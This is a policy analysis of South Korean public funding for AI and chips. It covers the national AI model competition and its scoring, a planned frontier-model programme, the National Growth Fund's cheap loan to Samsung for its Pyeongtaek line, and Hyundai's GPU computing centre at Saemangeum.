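Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks, counted for 40 points. Of these, 25 came from the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests in areas such as office work, programming, science and long documents, and 15 came from tests by a Korean state agency. For the user score, 49 professional AI users and a panel of 200 members of the public tried the models, and 185 of the panel responded, according to Money Today (2026).

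Motif had the best score on the Intelligence Index, with 47 out of 100 against 31 for LG. The ministry divided these scores by four, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index became a lead of about 4 points in the competition. But Motif scored almost 5 points lower than LG among users and 2.4 points lower among the experts.

The method of converting index scores into points probably decided which team was eliminated. If the ministry had given the best model on the index all 25 points and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished with about 79 points and LG with about 78, so LG would have been eliminated. Upstage would have advanced under either method. The ministry said it had settled the method with the teams beforehand and that none had objected. It also had a reason to limit the weight of benchmarks, since a developer can tune a model to do well on particular tests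 without making it more useful.

The third round began in September and runs to the end of January 2027. SK Telecom, Upstage and LG AI Research were still competing in early December 2026. 이 (2026) reported in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* that the ministry would choose two winners in mid-February and support them until the end of 2027. The ministry promised the three teams more of Nvidia's B200 GPUs for this round, and vice minister Ryu Je-myeong later spoke of about 1,000 GPUs per team.

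A ministry official told DigitalToday that the fund's investment would earn Upstage no extra points. An employee of another model developer remarked that the investment could still give Upstage an advantage, because a team with more capital can develop a better model. That advantage is over other start-ups, since SK Telecom and LG are much richer than Upstage even with the fund's money.

### How Solar compares

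The best independent evidence on Upstage's current model, Solar Open 2, comes from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the Intelligence Index. In August 2026 it scored Solar Open 2 at 37, ahead of SK Telecom's A.X K2 at 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 at 31. In November it gave 65 to Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model from the American developer Anthropic, and 36 to Muse Ember, a low-cost model from Meta. Small gaps mean little because the dates differ and Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, but the 28-point gap between Solar Open 2 and Claude Fable 5.2 is large.

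Solar Open 2 is an open-weight model, meaning that Upstage publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. It trails among open-weight models too. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes Motif 3, which the Korean competition eliminated, as the best open model from outside China. Motif 3 was 10 points ahead of Solar.

Upstage prefers to compare models on Tau2Bench, which tests whether a model can use software tools while serving a customer. In June its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented a score of 98%. DigitalToday gave 96.2% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and 98.5% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Upstage said Artificial Analysis had measured all three. The score is real progress, because Kim said the first Solar Open could not call tools at all. But three very different models all scored above 96%, so the test has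 become too easy to rank them.

The ministry's goal for the competition is a model with at least 95% of the performance of the best models released in the previous six months. If the ministry used the Intelligence Index and Fable 5.2 as the standard, a team would need about 62 points. Upstage would have to gain 25 points between August and January, which looks very unlikely. Kim's own, more modest goal was to have the best open-source model by the end of 2026.

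### The separate plan for 4.7 trillion won

By the summer the ministry had concluded that the competition would not produce a model to match the world's best. Ryu said in 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]* that companies and experts agreed Korea had to concentrate its resources instead of dividing them among teams. In September the ministry proposed spending 4.7 trillion won ($3.49 billion) on a "frontier" model, one comparable to the most capable in the world, as The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) reported.

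The ministry plans to take this money from the Future Response Fund, not the National Growth Fund. The Future Response Fund is a new government fund for long-term investment that is also meant to even out swings in tax revenue. In October the law to create it was still a proposal. The two programmes are easy to confuse because KDB will examine the applicants' finances.

| | Upstage investment | Model competition | Frontier plan |
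|---|---|---|---|
| State support | 130 billion won | GPUs and data | about 4.7 trillion won |
| Who pays | National Growth Fund (100 billion, from guaranteed bonds) and KDB (30 billion) | Science ministry | Future Response Fund |
| What the state receives | About 7% of Upstage | Korean models, but no shares | Shares in a company not yet chosen |
| Position in early December 2026 | Approved in April | Three teams left | In the 2027 budget |

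서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, broke the proposed 4.7 trillion won down into 3.85 trillion for 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, 800 billion for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data, and 25 billion for recruiting talent, which add up to 4.675 trillion. After the National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December, 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, gave the total as 4.6 trillion, which may be the same amount rounded down.

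More than four-fifths of the money would therefore go on Nvidia's hardware. The price of 385 million won (about $286,000) per GPU presumably includes servers and networking. The government would buy 10,000 GPUs from Nvidia for the model while the National Growth Fund pays for chips to compete with Nvidia's. The two policies are compatible because Rebellions and FuriosaAI design chips for inference, and a new model must first be trained. But the plan will do little for Korean chip designers unless the finished model also runs well on their chips.

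Ryu wants private investors to contribute about as much as the state. In October the ministry had not decided whether to set up a new company for the purpose, whether to allow foreign shareholders, or how to choose the recipient. 유 (2026) objected in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies still couldn't tell what they would gain by taking part. The ministry intended to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and choose a recipient in February at the earliest, so companies would have to apply before they knew who had won the competition. The two winners would not automatically get a place, though Ryu was considering giving them some preference.

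### Security, language and bargaining power

The best argument for a national model is that foreign suppliers can cut off access to their models. Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in September that access to the leading models depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, and cited a temporary US ban on Anthropic's Fable 5. Losing access would hurt companies sooner than a ban on GPU exports, because a company that uses a model over the internet loses it as soon as the supplier cuts it off.

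Bae Kyung-hoon argued that Korea needs its own frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations as the United States and China compete. A domestic model could also give Korean customers some bargaining power, even if it did not match the best American model. It would need to be good enough that they could credibly threaten to switch if a supplier raised prices or imposed harsh conditions.

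Upstage's case rests more on language, especially the Daum archive. A model trained on decades of Korean forums and news may well handle slang, local institutions and official documents better than a foreign one. The competition has not tested this claim, because the published results compare the Korean models only with one another. The same 185 members of the public could test it inexpensively by also trying a leading American model and a Chinese one, without knowing which was which.

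### Cost and the free alternatives

The main argument against the plan comes from Ryu's own remarks. He said that it would be unrealistic to aim to match American companies, given their enormous capital, and that 5 trillion won of public money with matching private investment might produce a model close to the best Chinese open ones. Korean companies can already download those Chinese models for free, so if the plan succeeds on Ryu's terms, Korea will have spent up to 10 trillion won of public and private money on a model comparable to them.

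Open weights also weaken the security argument, because nobody can withdraw a model that a Korean company has already copied to its own servers. But a Chinese developer might stop publishing its new models, and the armed forces may not trust a model whose training they cannot inspect. It would be cheaper to train the best open model further on Korean text and keep a smaller group of researchers who can build one from scratch. Naver's elimination shows how strongly the competition's rules discourage this kind of borrowing.

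Others worry that the money will crowd out other needs. Chae Hyo-geun of the Korea IT Service Industry Association told 김 that small companies can rarely afford to develop and run their own AI systems, and that the state should help them use existing services. Kim Ki-eung, a professor at KAIST, feared that the effort to catch up would leave too little for basic research and young scientists.

A Korean model also needs users. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, argued that the government should be the first customer of Korean AI companies and not build public chatbots itself, because a start-up with no sales record struggles to win customers. The ministry has set aside 250 billion won in 2027 for a service that will offer the whole population chatbots based on Korean models, with capacity for about 10 million users a day. It chose three consortia, led by Kakao, SK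 Telecom and KT, to run the service. This could give Korean models far more use than they have had, but people will be able to compare them with ChatGPT on the same phone.

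## Samsung's Pyeongtaek chip plant and the use of cheap loans

A loan to Samsung Electronics is by far the largest sum that the National Growth Fund has approved for a chip company. On 26 February 2026, a month before approving the investment in Rebellions, the fund's committee agreed to help finance Line 5, a new factory at Samsung's chip complex in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. Samsung was already one of the world's most profitable companies, so the loan may not have changed much.

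### The terms

The first phase of Line 5 will cost 8.8 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Pyeongtaek Plant 5 Selected*. Samsung is to pay 6.3 trillion won itself. The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund and Korea's five largest commercial banks are to lend the other 2.5 trillion won over five years, which could mean the time Samsung has to draw the money or the time until it must repay it. The fund is to charge about the interest rate on government bonds, and the banks between 3 and 4%.

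The February announcement did not break down the 2.5 trillion won by lender, but Korea Times' *5 major banks plan $350 million low-interest loan for Samsung chip plant* (2026) had earlier described planned loans of 100 billion won from each of the five banks and a separate loan of 2 trillion won. These add up to the approved amount, so the fund's share is almost certainly 2 trillion won. The FSC does not appear to have announced how much Samsung has drawn.

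The loan covers 28% of the first phase but only 4% of the whole project, which will cost 60 trillion won. More loans could follow. Under rules the government and KDB settled in early March, a company can normally borrow up to 10 trillion won from the programme, and up to 2 trillion a year. But officials can raise or waive these limits for megaprojects, which include Line 5, according to 류 (2026) in *150조 국민성장펀드, D램 등 '메가 프로젝트' 한도 빗장 풀었다*. When the fund lends alongside private banks, the support can reach 50–60% of a project's cost. Half the cost of the remaining phases would be about 26 trillion won, more than half of what the programme plans to lend to all companies in five years.

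The FSC expects the loan to strengthen Samsung in next-generation HBM and in foundry work for AI chips. How Samsung will divide the line between the two is less clear. The government listed the project as a foundry in December 2025, but Samsung decided to build it mainly because of demand for memory. More foundry capacity could help Rebellions, whose chips Samsung makes. More HBM would mostly go to Nvidia and other foreign buyers, although a larger supply might also ease the shortage for Korean chip designers. The reported loan terms reserve no capacity for those designers.

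Samsung has promised to set up a programme with the Korea Credit Guarantee Fund that will offer up to 200 billion won in loan guarantees. These let small suppliers borrow, because the guarantor will repay the bank if the supplier can't. Samsung also promised to test Korean equipment in each step of production. A trial in a working Samsung factory could be worth more to an equipment maker than a cheap loan, if Samsung buys the machines that pass.

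### From a guaranteed bond to a cheap loan

KDB lends the money it raises from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund's state-guaranteed bonds. It passes the borrower's interest payments on to the bondholders and redeems the bonds as the borrower repays the loan. The fund leaves out most of the margin that a commercial bank would add for its costs, its profit and the risk of default.

Suppose a bank would charge a company 40 billion won a year in interest on a loan of 1 trillion won, a rate of 4%. If the fund lends at 3% instead, the company pays 30 billion won a year and saves 10 billion. If the fund also pays 3% on its bonds, the interest it receives covers the interest it owes, and the state pays only for administration. If the fund pays 3.3% on its bonds, it is short by 3 billion won a year, and KDB has to make up the difference.

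The state also takes on the default risk that the bank would have charged for. If 1% of such borrowers defaulted each year and KDB recovered half of each defaulted loan, the expected loss on 1 trillion won would be 5 billion won a year. At a 3% default rate, it would be 15 billion won, more than the borrower saves. The expected loss on a loan to a borrower as safe as Samsung is close to zero, so cheap loans cost the state least when they go to companies that could easily have borrowed elsewhere.

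### The loan programme of 2024

The fund's loans continue a programme that the previous government announced in June 2024, when Korea's chip companies looked much weaker. The Asia Business Daily's *18 Trillion KRW Financial Package to Boost K-Semiconductor Launches Next Month* describes 17 trillion won of KDB loans for factories, equipment and research. Large companies would pay 0.8 to 1 percentage point less than KDB's usual rate, and small and medium-sized companies would pay 1.2 to 1.5 points less. Foreign chipmakers investing in Korea could also apply.

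The government promised to put up to 2 trillion won into KDB by 2027, half in cash and half in other assets. According to Daum's *Gov't announces $12B low-interest loan package for chip industry*, this money was meant to cover the cost of the low rate. If KDB lent out all 17 trillion won, a discount of one percentage point would cost it 170 billion won a year in lost interest, so 2 trillion won would cover the discount for almost 12 years.

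Lending began on a limited scale in the second half of 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Development Bank Launches 17 Trillion Won Low-Interest Semiconductor Loan* reported that KDB launched the full programme in January 2025, with 4.25 trillion won for that year. Companies could now borrow for up to 15 years at about 2%, close to the government's own rate at the time.

Kim Ki-tae, the official who designed both programmes, told The Asia Business Daily that the loans had "proved even more effective than subsidies". He mentioned good feedback from companies, but borrowers can be expected to like cheap loans. A better test would compare how much extra investment loans and subsidies each produce for the same public cost.

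For a company that can borrow freely, a loan that saves it 10 billion won a year in interest is worth the same as an annual grant of that amount. The loan may still cost the state less, because the state can borrow at a lower rate than the company and gets its principal back. The difference between a loan and a grant is much greater for a sound company that no bank will finance. A loan of 1 trillion won could get its factory built, while a grant of 10 billion won a year would be far too small.

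Kim's claim is therefore plausible for companies short of credit, but the largest prospective borrowers were not obviously short of it. Park, Kang and Kim (2024) reported in *Samsung seeks $3.6 billion in loans from KDB for chip investment* that Samsung was negotiating to borrow up to 5 trillion won at about 3.5%, and that SK hynix was considering borrowing 3 trillion. Together, these loans would have taken almost half of the programme. Samsung still had 91.7 trillion won in cash, although that was a quarter less than three years earlier and its chip business had lost heavily in 2023.

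Samsung had borrowed about 20 trillion won from its subsidiary Samsung Display at 4.6%. A KDB loan of 5 trillion won at 3.5% would have saved it 55 billion won a year compared with borrowing at that rate. In 2023 Samsung spent 48.3 trillion won on factories and equipment, almost 900 times as much. Such a small saving could hardly have determined how much Samsung built, even in a bad year.

### Whether Samsung would have built Line 5 anyway

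When the fund approved the loan, The Asia Business Daily reported that the support would let Samsung start operating Line 5 in 2028 instead of around 2030. But Verdict's *Samsung pledges $310bn for semiconductors* had reported in November 2025, before the fund's launch, that Samsung was already aiming for full operation by 2028 and that its emergency management committee had approved the line's structural framework.

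Samsung postponed Line 5 in 2024 because orders for memory were weak. KDB began offering cheap loans that summer, yet the project stayed on hold for more than a year. Samsung restarted it when AI increased the demand for memory, which suggests that demand mattered far more than the interest rate. The government had already announced the fund in September 2025, so Samsung may have expected a loan when it decided to restart the project, but the loan was small compared with the company's own resources.

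Those resources grew greatly during 2026. Samsung made an operating profit of 254.2 trillion won from January to September, more than four times the 56.9 trillion it spent on factories and equipment, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*. Its memory factories ran at full capacity, and its average price for memory was about 270% above the 2025 level. Its operating profit for July to September was 107.4 trillion won, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). At that rate, Samsung earned the equivalent of the 2.5 trillion won in a little over two days.

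The interest Samsung saves is much smaller still. In July 2025 it extended its loan from Samsung Display at 3.9%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Extends 20 Trillion Won Loan Agreement with Samsung Display*. A rate agreed within a group is only a rough guide to market rates. Compared with borrowing at that rate, if the fund charges 3% on 2 trillion won and the banks 3.5% on 500 billion, Samsung saves about 20 billion won a year once it has drawn the full amount, which is as much operating profit as it made every 25 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

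Samsung's investment plans lead to the same conclusion. Three weeks after the approval, Bloomberg's *Samsung to Invest Record $73 Billion in AI Chip Comeback Bid* (2026) reported that Samsung would spend more than 110 trillion won on chip capacity and research in 2026, mainly to catch up with SK hynix in HBM. In June, Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026) set out about 2,450 trillion won of investment in Korea by 2040. Samsung can change this long-term guideline, but the loan is only about a thousandth of the planned amount. In October, the company announced a quarterly dividend of 30 trillion won, 12 times the loan, as EconoTimes' *Samsung’s Q3 Operating Profit Tops 100 Trillion Won on Chip Demand* (2026) reported.

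The committee could not have known in February how high memory prices would rise, but Samsung had already made a record profit in the last quarter of 2025 and did not need rescuing.

The best remaining argument for the loan is that it protects construction against a slump. Chip sales rise and fall sharply, and Samsung had already stopped work on this line once, so cheap money that it can draw over several years might keep construction going through the next downturn. But the fund could instead have promised to lend only if Samsung's profits fell below an agreed level, which would have kept the 2 trillion won free for other borrowers in the meantime. Samsung would almost certainly have built Line 5 without the loan, but the loan is more likely to have secured the promises to suppliers.

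### SK hynix and the smaller borrowers

SK hynix does not appear to have received a loan from the National Growth Fund. In *Korea's National Growth Fund Targets SK Hynix's Yongin Cluster* (December 2025), Kim expected the company's new Yongin complex to be the fund's first investment, but the megaproject there covers energy infrastructure. In August 2026, SK hynix announced that it would invest about 54 trillion won in two more factories, one in Yongin and one in Cheongju (w.media, *SK hynix invests US$ 38.1 billion in two new AI memory fabs*, 2026).

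Both memory makers have also taken KDB loans outside the fund, which do not count towards its approvals. Chen and Wang reported an additional 500 billion won for SK hynix in *SK Hynix taps US$340M state loan to ramp up HBM production*, and DIGITIMES reported 800 billion won for Samsung.

The fund's other loans to the chip industry have gone to suppliers. In June it approved 370 billion won for three projects, including wind power, undersea cables and a larger plant for memory substrates, the boards on which chips sit (메트로신문, *국민성장펀드, AI 전력·반도체 공급망에 3700억원 지원*, 2026). In July it approved 50 billion won for Techwing, which makes equipment for testing HBM. The subtitle of The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Provide 1.3 Trillion Won Low-Interest Loan* mistakenly gives ten times that amount. In November the fund approved 530 billion won in loans for Doosan to increase its production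 of copper-clad laminate, a material for chip substrates, by about half (도, *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*, 2026). The Doosan total may include money from private banks.

Kim Sang-bong, an economist at Hansung University, warned in Korea JoongAng Daily that if the government mainly expanded loans, financially weak small and medium-sized firms might use them to refinance old debt instead of investing. For example, a firm that owes 50 billion won at 6% interest could replace that debt with a 3% loan and save 1.5 billion won a year without buying any equipment. That might keep the firm in business, but it would not increase the country's capacity to make chips.

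KDB can reduce this danger by releasing loan money only against bills for new equipment. Even then, a firm that had planned to buy the equipment with its own cash could use that cash to pay off old debt. Samsung does not fit Kim Sang-bong's description of a weak firm, but it could similarly use the loan for equipment it had planned to buy anyway and spend its own money on dividends or other projects.

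The fund's rules do little to identify companies that need the money. 류 reported that the rules list 90 strategic technologies, such as DRAM (the main type of computer memory) made on a process of 16 nanometres or less. Such criteria can exclude a firm with outdated products, but they also admit a company that would have invested without the fund's help. The loans should help most when they go to a supplier that has firm orders but too little collateral for a bank loan. Kim Sang-bong wanted tighter standards for finding innovative companies, and more direct investment.

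### One loan against three start-ups

The fund approved 720 billion won of its own money for stakes in Rebellions, Upstage and FuriosaAI. Its share of the Samsung loan is likely to be 2 trillion won, 2.8 times as much. The three companies' financing rounds, as the FSC announced them, total 1.96 trillion won including private money, less than the 2.5 trillion won that Samsung may borrow from the fund and the banks.

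Financial News put approvals for the first four megaprojects at 6.6 trillion won by March 2026, of which the Samsung loan made up 38%. If the whole loan counts towards 2026, it uses 60% of the 4.2 trillion won planned for semiconductors that year. To invest the same amount in shares, the committee would have needed to find and examine ten companies that could each use as much of the fund's money as Rebellions. Officials with a yearly target therefore have a good reason to prefer large loans to established companies.

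The totals also combine very different risks. The state could lose all 250 billion won it put into Rebellions, while Samsung will almost certainly repay its loan. Samsung benefits only from the cheaper interest, which saves it at most about 100 billion won over five years, as much as the fund agreed to invest in Upstage. The loan earns the fund almost nothing to offset losses on the start-ups.

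## Hyundai's AI computing centre at Saemangeum

On 26 November 2026 the National Growth Fund's committee approved 2.2041 trillion won (about $1.65 billion) for HMG AI Factory, a company that Hyundai Motor Group created for the project. The package combines a share purchase with a low-interest loan, the two kinds of support the fund had given chip companies. HMG AI Factory plans to buy roughly 20,000 GPUs and rent them out within the group, to Hyundai Motor and Kia among others, for work on self-driving cars and robots. Most of the money will probably go to Nvidia, the company that the K-Nvidia project is meant to challenge. The package made up about half of the 4.3 trillion won that the committee approved for five projects that day, according to Choi (2026), in *Korea backs Hyundai AI project in W4.3tr growth fund approvals*.

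### Who supplies the money

The 2.2 trillion won is again the total for all investors. 도 gave the amounts for each, from which the percentages follow:

| Billion won | Shares | Loans | Total | Part of package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Strategic Industry Fund | 216 | 1,000 | 1,216 | 55% |
| Hyundai affiliates | 224.8 | none | 224.8 | 10% |
| Private lenders | none | 763.3 | 763.3 | 35% |
| Total | 440.8 | 1,763.3 | 2,204.1 | 100% |

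Hyundai provides a tenth of the money but keeps control because its affiliates will together hold 51% of the shares. Hyundai AutoEver, the group's IT company, is to buy 26% for 114.6 billion won, according to 남 (2026), in *현대오토에버, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 1146억원 투자…GPUaaS 사업 진출*. Other affiliates would hold the remaining 25%. The fund would be the largest single shareholder, with 49%.

The committee has approved this money, but the company will probably draw it over several years. AutoEver plans to pay for its shares in six instalments between 2026 and the end of 2031, and it warned that the dates and the size of its stake could change.

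The package comes to 110 million won per GPU. The science ministry has budgeted 385 million won for each Vera Rubin GPU in its frontier model plan, three and a half times as much. Hyundai may be buying an older generation, or the ministry's price may include more of the surrounding equipment.

### Training cars and robots

The government calls this field physical AI, meaning AI that perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts on them. It sees an opening for Korean manufacturers because no company dominates the market yet, as 이 (2026) reported in *AI로 제조업 대전환… 로봇·반도체 등 6개분야에 16兆 푼다*. In July the FSC said about 16 trillion won of the fund's 30 trillion for 2026 would go to physical AI. That figure includes semiconductors, batteries and defence, so it overlaps with the 10 trillion won for AI and semiconductors.

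Hyundai intends to develop its own models for cars and robots but buy AI for office work. It will use much of the computing power for "end-to-end" driving systems, in which one neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. Older systems use separate programs to recognise objects, predict their movements and plan a route. An end-to-end network typically trains on recordings of real journeys, learning to make the choices the human driver made.

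Recordings contain few examples of the most dangerous situations, such as an obstacle appearing suddenly in heavy rain. So Hyundai plans to simulate them and train its networks on the results, according to 송 (2026) in *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 내년 착공…9조원 투자 속도*. Its goal is at least "level 4" driving, in which the car can drive itself under set conditions without a human ready to take over. Robots would practise in a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real place. Engineers would use the same computers to run virtual crash tests and to study airflow and battery heat.

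A finished driving model has to run on a chip inside the car because a response from a distant data centre would take too long. Most of the work at Saemangeum will therefore probably be training and simulation, where GPUs are strongest and Korean NPUs are least useful.

### The 9 trillion won plan

The GPU purchase is the first project in Hyundai's plan to invest about 9 trillion won at Saemangeum, reclaimed land on the west coast. The group signed an agreement with the government and North Jeolla Province in February 2026. In April it reached a financing agreement with KDB and other state lenders, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Group to Accelerate Building a 'Saemangeum Hub'* (2026), and eight days later the FSC made Saemangeum a megaproject.

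Almost two-thirds of the 9 trillion won is for the data centre. 양 (2026), in *엔비디아 품은 현대차 '새만금 AI'···'피지컬 AI' 거점 기대*, reported that it would cost about 5.8 trillion won and eventually hold 50,000 GPUs, which Hyundai would install in stages. Another 400 billion won would pay for factories that could make 30,000 robots a year. The plan also includes solar farms, a plant that makes hydrogen from water, and a "hydrogen city".

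The budget for the data centre looks too small. At 110 million won each, 50,000 GPUs would cost 5.5 trillion won, leaving 300 billion won for the building, cooling and electrical equipment. Unless the approved package covers much more than chips, Hyundai will have to find cheaper GPUs for the later stages or spend more than it has announced.

Saemangeum counts towards the fund's aim of placing 40% of its money outside the capital region. If the FSC counts the whole package, the package makes up 18% of the 12 trillion won planned for the regions in 2026. The benefit to North Jeolla will come later and may be smaller than this share suggests. Data centres employ few people once they are running, and the robot factories, which would probably employ more, account for less than 5% of Hyundai's plan. HMG AI Factory intends to run its service from other sites until the centre opens. If those sites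 are near Seoul, money that the fund classes as regional will be used in the capital region for the first years.

### Timetable and power

Hyundai has divided the data centre project between two companies. One will construct the building and its infrastructure, while HMG AI Factory will buy and operate the GPUs. The group plans to begin construction in March 2027, after completing the detailed design and getting permits, and to start full service in early 2030.

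Jin Eun-sook, who heads information technology at Hyundai Motor and Kia, said in August that the group had chosen a 500-megawatt site (설, 2026, *현대차, AI 직접 만든다⋯새만금 500MW 데이터센터에 엔비디아 GPU 확보*). That is far more power than the first GPUs need, which leaves a great deal of room for expansion. If each one takes 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 20,000 would draw 40 megawatts and 50,000 would draw 100.

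In September Hyundai set up a company to build 200 megawatts of solar power. Solar farms in Korea produce about 15% of their rated output on average, because of night, cloud and winter, so this one would average about 30 megawatts. Even with perfect storage, it could not run the first 20,000 GPUs. The hydrogen plant, also rated at 200 megawatts, could use everything the farm produces at midday. The full plan's gigawatt of solar would average about 150 megawatts, but Hyundai wants to train its driving systems 24 hours a day. The centre will need a large grid connection, and Hyundai does not appear to have said when it will get one.

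### Who loses if the GPUs lose value

HMG AI Factory is a special purpose company, a company created for a single project. It will own the GPUs and repay its debts from the rent it collects. If it fails, its lenders can normally claim only its own assets. They can't demand repayment from Hyundai Motor or Kia unless those companies have guaranteed the loans. This arrangement lets the state invest in one project without buying shares in a carmaker, but it can also leave the state with losses that the carmaker would otherwise have borne.

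GPUs are poor security for a long loan. A building may be useful for decades, but new generations of AI chips now arrive about once a year (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Approves $1.65 Billion for Hyundai to Buy 20,000 GPUs*). Each generation does more work for the same electricity, so customers will pay less for the old ones over time. Loans make up 80% of the package, and the amount owed doesn't fall as the chips lose value.

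The FSC does not appear to have published the length of the loans, the interest rate or the security. For illustration, suppose HMG AI Factory spends the whole package on GPUs at once and repays the loans in five equal yearly instalments. The table shows what it would owe and what the GPUs would be worth, in billions of won, at two rates of depreciation:

| After | Loans outstanding | GPU value, falling 30% a year | GPU value, falling 40% a year |
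|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 1,763 | 2,204 | 2,204 |
| 1 year | 1,411 | 1,543 | 1,322 |
| 2 years | 1,058 | 1,080 | 793 |
| 3 years | 705 | 756 | 476 |
| 4 years | 353 | 529 | 286 |

If the GPUs lose 30% of their value each year, they are always worth slightly more than the debt. At 40%, they are worth less than the debt from the first year, and the gap is widest after two years, at about 265 billion won.

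If the company failed at that point and its creditors sold the GPUs, the shareholders would lose their whole investment and the lenders would bear the 265 billion won shortfall. If the lenders all ranked equally, the fund would lose 150 billion won of its loan and the private lenders would lose 115 billion. The fund would also lose its 216 billion won of shares, bringing its total loss to 366 billion, while Hyundai would lose at most 225 billion. Hyundai could lose less if its affiliates still owed instalments and did not have to pay them after a failure. A longer loan would increase the risk, because the debt would fall more slowly while the chips lost value just as fast.

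However, HMG AI Factory can repay its lenders even if nobody would buy the chips, as long as Hyundai Motor and Kia keep paying the agreed rent. The carmakers then bear the depreciation, because they keep paying the old price when newer chips are cheaper to rent.

With five-year loans at 3%, the company would owe an average of about 384 billion won a year in principal and interest. That comes to 19 million won per GPU, or about $1.64 for every hour of the year, before electricity, staff, rent for the building or any return to shareholders. If other companies offered the same computing for less than the full cost, Hyundai's affiliates would want to leave, and could do so if their leases were short. The state's risk therefore depends more on the length of the leases than on the market for used GPUs. Leases as long as the loans would make the fund's position almost as safe as lending to Hyundai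 directly. Hyundai's reputation with banks also gives it a reason to support the company even where the contracts don't require it.

The timetable adds a further risk, because GPUs that lost 30% of their value each year would keep only about a third of it by the time the centre opens. The plan to use other sites matters because storing the GPUs until 2030 would waste much of their value. Buying in stages would also help, and AutoEver's instalments suggest that the group intends to do so.

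### Buying from Nvidia

Hyundai has not said which GPUs it will buy, but they will almost certainly be Nvidia's. In October 2025 the group set a goal of using 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the same number it later planned for Saemangeum. During a visit to Korea in June 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, expressed interest in joining the project. Two months later Jin said Hyundai was getting as many GPUs as it needed through its partnership with Nvidia.

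Huang's resignation that autumn raised some doubt about Nvidia's Korean commitments. The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026) reports that Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said on 13 November that Nvidia had confirmed it would deploy up to 260,000 GPUs in the country. Hyundai is a partner in that agreement, along with the government, Samsung, SK and Naver Cloud.

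The fund planned from the beginning to finance foreign GPUs. The first projects the FSC presented, in December 2025, included large clusters of Nvidia GPUs, according to Lokmat Times' *S. Korea to funnel public growth fund into AI, semiconductors*. The fund has approved 1.2 trillion won of its own money for Hyundai's GPUs, nearly twice the 620 billion won it approved for Rebellions and FuriosaAI together.

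Bae's answer to the apparent contradiction is the "two-track" policy he described in March, of buying GPUs while building up a market for domestic NPUs (Asia Business Daily, 2026). This makes sense for Hyundai, because the group has to train its driving models now and no Korean chip has been proven capable of that job. If a carmaker had to wait for one, Korea could lose more in cars and robots than it gained in chips.

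But this project lacks the second track. The reported terms don't require HMG AI Factory to buy or test any Korean NPUs, even though it also plans to run finished models. A requirement to spend 5% of the package on Korean chips would have created about 110 billion won of demand, more than three times Rebellions' 2025 revenue. DeepX and Mobilint, which design chips for robots and other devices, could have asked for trials in Hyundai's products. Without such a condition, Hyundai's engineers will spend years writing software for Nvidia's hardware, and changing supplier will become more expensive.

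The fund had more bargaining power here than with Samsung, because it is taking on nearly half of the shareholders' risk as well as lending. Hyundai set its goal of 50,000 GPUs before the fund's launch, so it would probably have bought many of them anyway. Trade minister Kim Jung-kwan argued in July that even large companies find it hard to commit to AI infrastructure on this scale, and hoped the fund would help them do so. That is a reasonable argument for sharing the risk of an uncertain project, and the support may well have made the first purchase larger or earlier, but the state could just as reasonably have asked for something in return.

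### The national AI computing centre

The fund is also helping to build a computing centre for wider use. On 30 April, the day it backed Upstage, the committee approved an investment in the national AI computing centre at Solaseado, a development in Haenam, South Jeolla Province. A special purpose company with public and private shareholders will build and operate the centre, which is to have 15,000 GPUs and NPUs and cost about 2.5 trillion won.

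Digital Today's *National AI computing centre to get Public Growth Fund investment* broke down the company's 400 billion won of capital. Private investors are to supply 284 billion and the government budget 80 billion, which KDB will invest on the state's behalf. An infrastructure fund at the Industrial Bank of Korea is to add 18 billion. The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund is to add another 18 billion, which would give it 4.5% of the national centre, compared with 49% of a company that serves a single business group.

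The fund's contribution may have grown since. The centre planned to borrow about 2 trillion won for construction and chips, and the 4.14 trillion won of approvals on 28 May also included data centres, as Asia Business Daily reported. Capital would cover 16% of the centre's cost and loans the rest, so it would have even less protection against falling GPU prices than HMG AI Factory. It also has to find customers, while Hyundai's company starts with its own group as tenants.

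The FSC expects the centre to reduce dependence on foreign GPUs in the medium to long term. That depends on how many of the 15,000 chips are Korean, but the announcement gave only a combined figure for GPUs and NPUs and set no minimum for domestic chips. A public centre is a better place than Saemangeum to try Korean chips, because many of its users will want to run finished models and can compare GPUs and NPUs on the same task. Even a fifth of the total would be only 3,000 chips, or 15% of the cards FuriosaAI expects to make in 2026. The order would help a Korean designer more by showing other customers that its chips work than by bringing in revenue.

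## Private fund managers and small savers as co-investors

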